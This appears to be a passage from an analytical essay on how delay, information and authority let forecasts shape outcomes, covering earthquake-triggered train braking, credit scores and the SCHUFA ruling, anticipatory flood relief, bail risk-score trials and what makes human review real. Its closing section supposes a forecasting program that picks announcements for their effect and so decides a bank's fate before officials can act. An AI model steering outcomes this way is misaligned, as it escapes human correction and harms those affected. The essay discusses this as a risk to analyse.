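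New disturbances make delay more harmful. Suppose gusts of wind add up to 1 degree of tilt in each 2-second step, while the existing tilt doubles. A controller with perfect and immediate measurements can cancel everything except the latest gust, so it can keep the tilt within 1 degree. If its measurements are one step old, it can only guarantee a tilt within 3 degrees, because an unseen gust has doubled and another has arrived. With a delay of five steps, or 10 seconds, it can only guarantee a tilt within 63 degrees. More precise measurements wouldn't help, because the latest gusts came after the controller's last measurement.

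### How much information control requires

A controller also needs enough information to choose the right correction. Control engineers call the minimum amount the *data-rate theorem*. It applies to linear systems, in which doubling an error doubles its effect on the next step. Engineers can usually divide the error in such a system into *modes*, patterns that each grow or shrink by a constant factor. If λ is the factor for one mode, the mode is unstable when |λ| is greater than 1. To stabilise the system, the controller needs

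bits per step > sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable modes

Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace the earliest results of this kind to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul, and note that later researchers proved more general versions. They explain that with n bits, a controller can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, and so can choose among at most 2ⁿ corrections. The faster the possible states spread out, the more corrections it needs.

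For a tilt that doubles each step, log₂2 is 1, so the controller needs more than 1 bit per step. Suppose its estimate places the tilt only between −1 and +1 degrees, a range of 2 degrees. A 1-bit message can give the direction of the tilt, which cuts the range to 1 degree, but the range doubles back to 2 by the next step. A 2-bit message cuts the range to half a degree, which doubles to 1, so the uncertainty halves every step and the controller can bring the rocket upright. A second mode that grew by a factor of 1.5 per step would raise the threshold to about 1.58 bits, while one that shrank by itself would add nothing.

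The theorem also limits what a slow reviewer can do. Suppose the rocket's only feedback comes from a person who looks at it every 10 seconds and switches one fixed correction on or off. The tilt grows 32-fold between looks, so stabilising the rocket takes more than 5 bits per look. An on-or-off choice carries at most 1 bit, so even a reviewer with perfect judgement could not stabilise it. The reviewer could instead approve or reject a detailed correction calculated by a computer, but then most of the information would come from the computer.

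This version of the theorem assumes that messages arrive immediately. *Interplay Between Transmission Delay, Average Data Rate, and Performance* (Barforooshan, Østergaard and Derpich, 2017) shows that, in systems with random disturbances and a constant delay, a longer delay raises the data rate needed to keep the output's long-run variation at the same level.

Delay can also destroy information carried by a message's timing. *Stabilizing a linear system using phone calls when time is information* (Khojasteh, Franceschetti and Ranade, 2018) considers a sensor that can communicate with the controller only by choosing when to ring it. With short delays, the timing of the rings can be enough to stabilise the system. With long random delays, the controller can't tell whether the sensor rang late or the connection was slow. When the delays follow an exponential distribution, the rings carry at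 most 1/(e × average delay) units of information per second, and each doubling of the error requires 0.693 units. An error that doubles every 2 seconds therefore requires 0.347 units per second, so this method fails once the average delay exceeds about 1.06 seconds.

Real processes are seldom linear for long. A tilting rocket breaks up or hits the ground, and a rumour stops spreading once everyone has heard it. The theorem is most useful for small errors near the target, which are also the errors a controller has the best chance of correcting.

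### How Metrolink automated its brakes

ShakeAlert, the early-warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates in California, Oregon and Washington, detects the fast, weak waves from an earthquake that has already begun and forecasts the shaking that the slower, stronger waves will cause. It does not predict when earthquakes will start. Metrolink, a commuter railway serving six counties in southern California, first used ShakeAlert's forecasts to warn its drivers and later to stop its trains.

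Cal OES's *ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning in Rail Systems*, a USGS case study from August 2022, describes how Metrolink went from sending earthquake messages to train drivers to braking trains automatically. Metrolink already had Positive Train Control, which can slow or stop trains to prevent collisions and derailments. In September 2021 it began using this system to send the messages to drivers on its 91/Perris Valley line, who had to apply the brakes themselves. In May 2022 it made the messages trigger the brakes automatically on that line, to reduce human error, including slow reactions by crews.

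Metrolink connected ShakeAlert's earthquake warnings to its trains' brakes, so that a warning could trigger braking. This didn't require a better forecast, and ShakeAlert supplied the forecasts both before and after the change. Metrolink's software sends each train a command to slow down or stop, depending on the expected shaking, and can make it stop before a tunnel or bridge. Metrolink chose the shaking thresholds after analysing which ones would protect trains without interrupting service too often.

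In 2023, automatic braking covered all the lines that Metrolink owns and operates, according to Rodriguez (2025) in *Metrolink’s Earthquake Warning System Proves Life-Saving Potential*. On 14 April 2025, a magnitude 5.2 earthquake struck near Julian in San Diego County. The system halted three trains on the San Bernardino Line, and trains on three other lines received messages or slowed down. Metrolink's *Safety Innovation* (2025) describes these as the system's first full stops. Rodriguez, who manages Metrolink's on-board control systems, says it had slowed trains in earlier earthquakes. Neither account mentions damaged track, so the event is good evidence that the automatic brakes work, but not that they prevented a derailment.

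BART has a similar system that brakes trains automatically. *Earthquake Safety*, published by BART, puts the maximum warning at about 50 seconds, for earthquakes at the edge of the monitored region or beyond it. Trains take about 20 seconds to slow from 70 to 27 miles an hour. Earthquakes centred within the BART region give no early warning, but automatic braking still saves the time a driver would need to react. When a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck near Napa in 2014, the system activated correctly, but no trains were running at 3.20 in the morning.

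### Late, missed and false alerts

*The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) puts the general limit for delivering a useful warning at 20 seconds after an earthquake starts. Phone apps generally delivered ShakeAlert's warnings in under 5 seconds, while the federal government's Wireless Emergency Alerts took from a few seconds to more than 10. In the earlier time budget, a 10-second delivery would use nearly half the lead time, leaving too little for the train to stop before the shaking, even with automatic brakes.

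Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert sent 41 public alerts and missed 12 earthquakes. It mislocated seven of those 12 and underestimated the magnitude of the other five, according to Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025). Some of the missed earthquakes were offshore or at the edge of the sensor network. The 41 alerts were for earthquakes that caused light shaking and little damage, so they are limited evidence of how well the system would perform in a major one.

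On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent a false warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Phones sounded as far away as San Francisco. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) quotes a project scientist who called the alert the system's first mistaken warning since public alerts began in 2019.

An alert requires data from at least four sensors, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. This rule gives much less protection when several sensors can fail for the same reason. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reports false readings from five stations. Faulty communications through Reno affected three of them, the fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise. If four sensors each independently gave a false reading one time in 1,000,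 all four would do so together one time in a trillion. If three of them shared a link that failed one time in 1,000, the chance would be about one in a million.

Staff are on watch at all hours, but they checked the data only after the alert had gone out. They could remove the earthquake from the website, but by then phones had already sounded. The USGS also temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which lowered the risk of another false alarm but left fewer sensors in the area. Its account lists alerts to phones and does not mention trains or other automatic equipment. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) describes how the USGS detection software reported several more earthquakes that had not happened in March 2026. Their supposed magnitudes were between 3.2 and 3.8, and no phone alarms sounded.

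People may also receive alerts for real earthquakes that they barely feel. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County, California, triggered phone alerts in northern Nevada, more than 180 miles away (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). Phones in Oakland and Berkeley also sounded. The system sends alerts wherever it predicts shaking that is at least "weak" (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*).

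### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold gives an earlier warning, because the software doesn't have to wait for evidence that the earthquake will be large, but it also stops more trains unnecessarily. Minson and colleagues measured this trade-off by combining BART's track map with a simulated 1,000-year record of earthquakes. They assumed that track damage starts when shaking exceeds 120 gal (1 gal is an acceleration of one centimetre per second squared).

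| Forecast shaking that stops the trains | Frequency of stops | Average warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gal | about 3.5 a year | 11.7 seconds |
| 40 gal | about 1 a year | 8.4 seconds |
| 120 gal | about 2 a decade | 7.1 seconds |

At 40 gal, 78 per cent of the stops would be precautionary, with no damaging shaking anywhere on the network. The average warning of 8.4 seconds is half the time a train needs to stop from 50 miles an hour, but braking for that long would roughly halve the train's speed and cut its stopping distance from 186 metres to 46.

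The places with the worst shaking get the least warning, so average warning times make the warnings look more useful than they are. Where shaking exceeded 120 gal, the 120-gal threshold gave an average warning of 3.3 seconds, and a train with that much warning would cover about 120 metres of possibly damaged track. The 10-gal threshold raised the average warning to 7.5 seconds, which would cut the distance to about 56 metres.

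Most trains are in less immediate danger, because their main risk is running onto damaged track ahead. A train travelling at 50 miles an hour takes 144 seconds to reach damage 2 miles away. Its driver could read the message, call the control room and still stop comfortably. The same earthquake therefore leaves time for human review on some trains but not others.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Minson and colleagues divide the expected loss from running over a mile of damaged track by the cost of stopping the network. If that mile carries a 50 per cent chance of a derailment costing $1.6 million, and each stop costs $1,000, the ratio is 800. Above about that ratio, the best forecast-based system, which has a threshold of 80 gal, outperforms trackside instruments that trigger at 120 gal. If a derailment cost $100 million and a stop cost $100,000, the same chance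 of derailment would give a ratio of only 500, and waiting for the trackside measurement would be cheaper.

These results assume perfect forecasts and no delay in computing or transmission, so they overstate the benefit of forecasting. In practice, shaking typically differs from the forecast by a factor of about two. The researchers also could not estimate how well the trackside instruments would do with a lower threshold. The record of Japan's bullet-train network indicates how often precautionary stops are unnecessary. In the first 20 years of its warning system, alerts stopped the trains 100 times, but the track was deformed on only two of those occasions, neither time badly enough to threaten a derailment.

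### Waiting until the pilot has no time left

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that delays taking control for as long as it can. Its designers gave top priority to doing no harm, then to staying out of the pilot's way, and only then to preventing collisions. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until that path would clear the ground by little more than the safe margin, then rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it. The system entered service in 2014, and the air force credits it with saving several pilots, including one who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

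Suppose a diving aircraft will hit the ground in 8 seconds and needs 4 seconds to recover. An alert pilot has up to 4 seconds to choose when and how to pull up. If the pilot has done nothing by then, a warning would come too late because the pilot would need about a second to react. Automatic recovery at that moment saves the aircraft and takes almost no useful choice away from the pilot.

This rule works because the ground does not move, the aircraft's path over the next few seconds is predictable, and the recovery time is known. It rarely works for a train close to an earthquake, because the forecast usually comes too late for the train to stop fully before the shaking arrives. Waiting any longer to brake only means that the train will be moving faster when the shaking starts.

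### Calculating longer or acting sooner

A longer calculation can improve a forecast, but it leaves less time to use it. Suppose damaging shaking will reach a train in 10 seconds, and braking takes 3 miles an hour off its speed each second. The longer the software calculates, the more likely it is to recognise the danger:

| Calculation time | Chance of recognising the danger | Speed lost if recognised (mph) | Average speed lost (mph) |
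|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60% | 27 | 16.2 |
| 3 seconds | 80% | 21 | 16.8 |
| 6 seconds | 90% | 12 | 10.8 |
| 9 seconds | 95% | 3 | 2.9 |

The 3-second calculation gives the best result of the four, although the longest one gives the most accurate forecast. If a faster computer finished the 3-second calculation in 1 second, the average loss of speed would rise to 21.6 miles an hour.

Faster computers help less when a warning system has to wait for evidence. An earthquake that will become large can look like a small one at first, because the fault is still breaking. In Minson and colleagues' simulation, a system that forecast shaking of 120 gal gave slightly less warning on average than trackside instruments that detected that level of shaking when it arrived, because the earthquake first had to grow large enough to justify the forecast. More computing power can't remove that wait, but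 a lower threshold shortens it.

More processors don't always shorten a calculation. They can run many forecasts side by side without producing the first one any sooner. For emergencies that last seconds, it is better to do the long calculations in advance. Engineers can simulate thousands of earthquakes over several weeks and choose a threshold, so that during an earthquake a railway's computer only has to compare the measured ground motion with that threshold.

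Faster calculation can also leave time for human review. If a flood will arrive in an hour and the forecast takes 40 minutes to calculate, there is too little time for a 30-minute review. Cutting the calculation to 10 minutes leaves 50 minutes for the review and for closing the flood gates. But the operator may use the extra time to compare more plans instead, which leaves no additional time for human review.

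### When slowing down restores human choice

Slowing a process helps if it delays the harm as well as the decision. If the rocket's tilt doubled every 20 seconds instead of every 2, it would grow by only 41 per cent during a 10-second review. Delaying the correction without slowing the tilt makes the tilt worse. Stock exchanges can pause trading to give people time to think, but operators cannot pause a missile in flight. When a forecast releases relief money days before a flood, people usually have time to review it.

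Holding every ShakeAlert message for a 30-second check might have stopped the false alert in December 2025, but it would also have made nearly every genuine warning useless, given the 20-second limit. Such a check makes sense for the USGS's website, where the delay does little harm.

Railways can reduce the danger from an earthquake by slowing their trains. A BART train at 27 miles an hour needs about 9 seconds and 54 metres to stop, roughly half the time and less than a third of the distance it needs at 50. Running every train at that speed would cause long delays all year to protect against an event that damages track about twice a decade. Slowing trains only after an alert causes much less delay, and staff can then decide whether to stop them, inspect the track or let them speed up again.

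This kind of provisional action gives people a real choice only if the action is safe to reverse and they can learn something during the delay. The staff who identified the false alert could check the sensor data, but a driver who sees only the word "earthquake" on a screen learns nothing more by looking at it for another 10 seconds.

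## Authority: how far a forecast settles the decision

Until May 2022, Metrolink's drivers read the earthquake messages and applied the brakes themselves. If they braked at every message, the messages already determined what the trains did, and automatic braking only saved time. Automatic braking changed much more if drivers ignored half the messages. The railway's rules gave drivers the same responsibility in either case, so only a record of what drivers did could establish how far the messages determined whether trains braked.

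*Formal authority* is the right to decide, which a law, contract or rulebook gives to a person or an office. A forecast's *effective authority* is how much the probability of an action changes when the forecast changes. A bank manager can have formal authority over every loan while a credit score has most of the effective authority.

### Measuring effective authority

The simplest measure compares what people do after a high forecast with what they do after a low one:

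effective authority = P(action | high forecast) − P(action | low forecast)

Suppose a credit agency estimates each small firm's risk of closing within a year and gives riskier firms lower scores. A bank refuses loans to 95 per cent of firms with low scores and 5 per cent of firms with high scores. The score's effective authority over refusals is the difference, 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. The authority would be 0 if the bank ignored the score, and 1 if it refused every firm with a low score and no firm with a high one.

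Authority describes the effect on the bank's decision. The effect on the firm also depends on how much harm a refusal does. If a firm closes within the year with probability 0.30 when the bank refuses the loan and 0.10 when it lends, refusal adds 0.20, and

influence of the score = 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

Giving a firm a low score instead of a high one therefore raises its chance of closing by 18 percentage points, even if nothing else about the firm changes. If the low score represents a 40 per cent risk and the high score a 10 per cent risk, a 30-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by 18 points, a sensitivity of 0.6. The multiplication assumes that the score affects the firm only through this bank's decision and that refusal does the same harm to both groups.

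It also assumes that the firms with low and high scores are otherwise similar, which they seldom are. A manager who never saw the scores might refuse 60 per cent of the low-scoring firms and 15 per cent of the high-scoring ones, because she noticed the same unpaid bills as the agency. The gap would be 0.45 even though the score had no authority. If the gap rose to 0.90 once she could see the scores, they would account for only the additional 0.45. Researchers can separate the two parts by showing the score in randomly chosen cases and hiding it in the rest.

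A score's average effect on decisions can also hide where the score has authority. If a bank refuses every firm that scores below 85, the difference between 84 and 86 decides the application, but a firm with 90 gains nothing by scoring 95. An auditor can measure the score's authority at the cutoff by comparing firms just above and just below it, as Hardt and colleagues proposed for content recommenders.

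### Five levels of delegation

An institution can give a forecasting system more or less of a decision. The table shows five levels for the same bank.

| Level | What the system does | How a person gets a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports a 40 per cent risk that the firm will close | She makes the decision herself |
| Recommendation | Adds the advice to refuse | She decides against the advice |
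| Default with a veto | Refuses the loan at noon tomorrow unless someone objects | She objects before noon |
| Trigger | Refuses every firm with a risk above 30 per cent | She changes the rule beforehand |
| Free choice within limits | Chooses the size, interest rate and terms of any loan up to €50,000 | She changes the limits or the system's goal |

Turning a forecast into a recommendation requires somebody to choose a threshold, and that choice depends on a judgement about which mistakes are worse. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that American courts use after an arrest, keeps the two steps separate. It first estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A separate formula then combines these scores with factors such as the local authorities' resources and tolerance of risk, and recommends either cash bail or release.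 Two counties could therefore give the same defendant the same scores but opposite recommendations.

A recommendation can have authority separate from that of the forecast behind it. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, judges' bail decisions changed when the state changed the recommendations attached to its risk scores, although the predictions stayed the same. One possible reason is that a judge who releases someone on official advice has an excuse if the release goes badly.

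With a default, doing nothing counts as agreement. If the bank's system refuses every high-risk firm and no others, and the manager vetoes one refusal in ten, the system's authority is 0.90, the same as in the first bank, where managers officially receive only information. If the deadline passes before anyone can object, the default works as a trigger, so a train driver with two seconds to respond has no useful veto.

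A trigger has an authority of 1 in each case it covers. At the last level, people decide less in advance than with a trigger. The system compares possible loans by their predicted results, as the planner with a world model did. The people who set the €50,000 limit cannot say which loan it will pick. This level also lets the system itself steer.

### The SCHUFA case

A European court had to decide how the law applies when formal and effective authority belong to different companies. SCHUFA, a private German company, collects financial information about people and sells banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to, for example, repay a loan. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries that she said were wrong.

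SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent and described its method in general terms. It refused to reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. In October 2018 she complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central question to the EU's highest court.

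The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA had no duties under Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21, 7 December 2023) that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

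The court considered three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Second, the decision had to rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. Third, the decision had to affect the person significantly, and the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

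The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the woman could not have used that right against either company. SCHUFA could have withheld the information because it was not the decision-maker, and the bank could not have supplied it because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

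The ruling does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows an automated decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person must then have safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene, to give her own view and to contest the decision. The Wiesbaden court doubted whether the German law on scoring was a valid authorisation, and the EU court left that question for it to decide.

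The test of whether a bank draws strongly on a score is close to a test of effective authority, but measuring that authority requires the refusal rates for both low and high scorers, and the court had evidence only for low scorers. Their 95 per cent refusal rate shows that the score matters only if the bank refuses far fewer high scorers, since a bank that refused 95 per cent of applicants at every score would give the score no authority. Nobody doubted that German banks lend much more readily to people with high scores, so the gap was probably large. But it remained unknown how much of the gap came from the score itself and how much from facts that the banks would have noticed anyway. The court also gave no figure for how large the score's role has to be.

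Nathan Genicot welcomed the result, but in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) he objected that the same score can be a decision for one bank and not for another, depending on how they use it. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a buyer will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may use it too. He suggested treating every score a credit agency produces as a decision. American law already requires agencies to disclose people's scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how buyers use the scores.

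Genicot is right that the rule's dependence on the buyer makes it hard to apply, but that dependence is not a flaw in the court's reasoning, because authority arises from how someone uses a forecast. Identical scores can have an authority of 0.9 in one bank and 0.1 in another. Genicot's proposed rule would reflect authority less accurately, but agencies could follow it in advance. That seems a reasonable exchange for a duty to explain, which burdens an agency little when nobody relies on the score, but it is harder to justify for a prohibition.

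### Article 22 after the judgment

The same court ruled on trade secrets in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. SCHUFA's answer to OQ gave a general description without the weights, and would probably not meet this standard.

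In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The change would let companies use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, which is how the court interpreted the article in the SCHUFA judgment. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

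The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains. The package was therefore not yet law in November 2026, and Article 22 still had the wording that the court had interpreted.

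### Relief money that follows a forecast

Aid agencies sometimes deliberately give forecasts full authority. Donors have traditionally paid for most disaster relief after the disaster, once officials have assessed the damage and appealed for money. Under *forecast-based financing*, also called anticipatory action, agencies and donors choose a forecast and a threshold before the flood or cyclone season, agree on what they will do if the forecast crosses it, and set the money aside. If the forecast then crosses the threshold, the money is released without a further appeal.

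A plan for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh used two thresholds as triggers. A forecast about ten days ahead started preparations, such as checking the lists of households, and a more reliable forecast about five days ahead released the money. The first trigger committed the agencies only to cheap steps that they could stop.

In 2025 humanitarian organisations activated plans of this kind 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million. That averages about $800,000 per activation, so most of these operations were small.

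Some activations are unnecessary even when the forecasts are good. If a plan activates ten times at an average forecast probability of 65 per cent, and the forecasts are well calibrated, three or four of the floods, on average, will not happen. A false activation is therefore weak evidence against the forecaster, and a plan with no false activations probably has too high a threshold.

The right probability threshold for acting early depends on what the money achieves with and without a flood. Suppose early action costs $1 million and prevents $2.5 million in losses if the flood comes. If it achieves nothing otherwise, it is worth doing when the probability of a flood exceeds 40 per cent. But cash still helps poor families when the river stays low. If that benefit is worth $500,000, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. For sandbags, which have little use in a dry year, it would stay closer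 to 40 per cent.

The best-known evidence on results comes from the Bangladesh plan. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households shortly before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared recipients with similar households that had received nothing. The recipients were about a third less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood, and were still eating better three months later. The researchers did not assign the money at random and compared early cash with no cash, so the result supports giving money to people in the path of a flood but does not show how much of the benefit came from giving it early.

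A relief trigger has an authority of 1 over the money but does not affect the river, so relief agencies can keep checking flood forecasts against the water level. A credit agency lacks this independent check, because refusing credit affects whether the firm survives. Flood forecasts do affect hunger and livestock losses through the relief they trigger, so a relief agency that set its threshold by predicted hunger instead of water level would lose the check too.

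Deciding everything beforehand protects the families from slow committees, but it also means nobody has to check whether this year's flood is unlike the ones in the plan. As with the boiler, a forecaster could distort a figure to set off the trigger, so the agencies also need to get the forecast from someone who gains nothing from the payment.

### Whether people follow or override the score

American courts provide the best evidence on whether a human decision-maker limits a forecast's authority. Judges there have formal authority over bail and sentencing, and some receive a risk score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) between 2017 and 2019. Software calculated scores for every defendant, but the judge saw them in only about half of the cases, chosen at random. The judge then either released the defendant on a signed promise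 to return or required a cash deposit.

Counts from 1,891 cases, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report, make it possible to calculate the score's effective authority:

| | PSA hidden from the judge | PSA shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended release | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
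| Gap | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Showing the judge the score added only 0.12 to the difference in how the two groups were treated, though with this number of cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.20. The judge treated the groups very differently even without seeing the score, because much of the same information was in the files. An estimate from the right-hand column alone would therefore overstate the score's authority, at 0.40.

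The rate of agreement overstates how much the judge relied on the recommendations, for the same reason. Decisions matched the recommendations in about three-quarters of the cases where the judge saw them, but also in 70 per cent of the cases where the judge did not.

The score also barely changed how often the judge required cash bail. The rate was 25 per cent of cases with the score hidden and 26 per cent with it shown, because an increase among people for whom the formula recommended cash bail nearly cancelled out a decrease among the others. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise found little overall impact on the judge's decisions. A forecast can therefore change what happens to individuals without changing the totals that officials usually watch.

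Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judge made wrong decisions, such as requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. They also estimated that following the formula in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who didn't need it, so giving this score more authority would probably have harmed defendants.

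A trial in one county measures how that county's judges responded at the time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates the same trial with judges who have different biases, to study how those biases would change the measured effect. The same software could therefore have a different effect in a county with different judges.

A forecast's authority can also fade, as it did in Virginia and Kentucky. Virginia adopted risk scores for sentencing statewide in 2002, and Kentucky made them mandatory for bail decisions in 2011, both in the hope of locking up fewer people. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which covers research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, reports that many judges ignored the recommendations. In Kentucky, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016, according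 to The Intercept (2020). Nobody monitored how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Kentucky's judges were also more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. A statewide average would have hidden this difference.

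Judges can override a score. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system in eight American jurisdictions and found that the officers who prepare the assessments can too. A study that records only the judge's decision may therefore miss an officer's earlier override.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find no sign of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In one laboratory experiment they describe, people changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In a statistical summary of 22 field studies, imprisonment fell after courts introduced risk scores, but more than half of those studies had serious weaknesses.

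Evidence from medicine suggests that this conclusion may not hold outside the courtroom. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. All the radiologists could see the images and had the formal authority to disagree with the suggestions. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

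The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A judge has a file, a hearing and a long habit of deciding such cases alone, and may think that a score based on a defendant's age and record leaves out what matters. A radiologist classifying a faint shadow has less to weigh against the machine's suggestion. The experiment also took place outside normal practice, so no patient would have suffered from a mistake. Still, it shows that a forecast can have high authority even when a human must make the decision. German lenders also kept the formal power to decide, and they refused almost everyone with a low score.

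### What makes human review real

A reviewer needs competence, meaning the ability to tell wrong forecasts from right ones. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects six of the 10 but also overturns 5 per cent of the 90 correct ones leaves 8.5 errors on average, only 1.5 fewer than the system made alone. If she overturns 10 per cent of the correct ones, she leaves 13 errors, three more than the system made alone. When a system is usually right, even a small rate of mistaken overrides can cancel most or all of the benefit of catching its errors.

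Some judges appear to have this competence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm they were overriding. Both the successful and the less successful judges used information beyond the score. The successful ones were more likely to detain people whose files showed violence or other aggravating facts, while the others were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

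That study also shows why a reviewer needs facts that the system lacks. A reviewer who sees only a score of 85.96 can't discover that SCHUFA has confused two people with the same name. She would need the underlying entries, some idea of how they affected the score, and a chance to hear from the applicant. A lender without these can offer the human intervention that Article 22 requires, but can't correct the most likely errors.

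Information is of little use without time to examine it. If a clerk has seven hours to sign 200 refusals, she has about two minutes for each. If checking an applicant's records takes 10 minutes, she can check 42 of them and must sign the other 158 on trust. Doubling the number of applications would increase the score's authority, even if the rules, the staff and the software stayed the same.

Finally, she needs the power to overrule the score, which depends on what happens to her afterwards. If she overrides a refusal and the firm defaults, she is held responsible for the loan. If she lets a mistaken refusal stand, the bank never learns that the firm would have paid. A cautious clerk will therefore follow the score even when she doubts it. The bank could reduce this pressure by lending to a small random sample of the firms it would otherwise refuse, which would reveal some of the mistaken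 refusals. The opposite problem arose in Kentucky, where judges who could ignore the scores without consequence had little reason to consider them.

An institution can test its reviewers by planting errors. It might add 20 altered scores to a clerk's files each month and count how many she catches, with a second person ready to correct the results before they affect anyone. High authority is a concern only for the false scores, since a good forecast ought to change decisions. In the mammogram experiment, false scores evidently had high authority over the least experienced radiologists.

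## All three together: markets, nuclear warning and widely trusted forecasters

A false forecast with high authority can do great harm without giving the forecaster control of the result. A forecaster controls an outcome when three things are true together:

- **Compute:** it can compare its possible outputs by their effects, and choose one, within a single decision cycle, the time between an observation and the action that follows.
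- **Latency:** the action takes effect before others can reverse it.
- **Authority:** the action largely settles the outcome.

This combined condition is a synthesis of the evidence above, not a theorem or an established definition. The newspaper that forecasts a bank's failure can illustrate it. Suppose its program can estimate the effects of a hundred possible announcements in a minute, most depositors act on whatever it prints, and the bank could run out of cash on Saturday although the central bank can't arrange a loan until Monday. A program that chose Saturday's announcement for its effect would decide whether the bank survived. Removing any one element leaves something weaker:

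| Missing element | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The program can't compare announcements, and a fixed rule sets off withdrawals when its estimate is high | A trigger |
| Latency | Officials read the forecast and can lend before the cash runs out | An adviser |
| Authority | Depositors ignore the newspaper | A planner without power |

All three elements come in degrees, and a forecaster that has them may still report honestly, depending on how its developers trained and selected it. Accidents are a danger as well as control, since a trigger that fires by mistake can ruin a bank as thoroughly as a program that steers it toward failure.

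### How a large trader moves the price

In a market, a forecast becomes an action as soon as somebody trades on it. Whether the trade also changes the outcome depends mostly on its size.

Suppose a share costs £100 and sellers offer 1,000 shares at that price, 1,000 more at £100.10, and so on in steps of 10 pence. A trader who expects the price to reach £102 and buys 100 shares pays £100 each, and the price stays at £100. If she buys 20,000, she buys every share offered up to £101.90 and pays £100.95 on average. The next share costs £102, so her purchase has made her forecast true by raising the price. Economists call this effect of trading on prices *price impact*.

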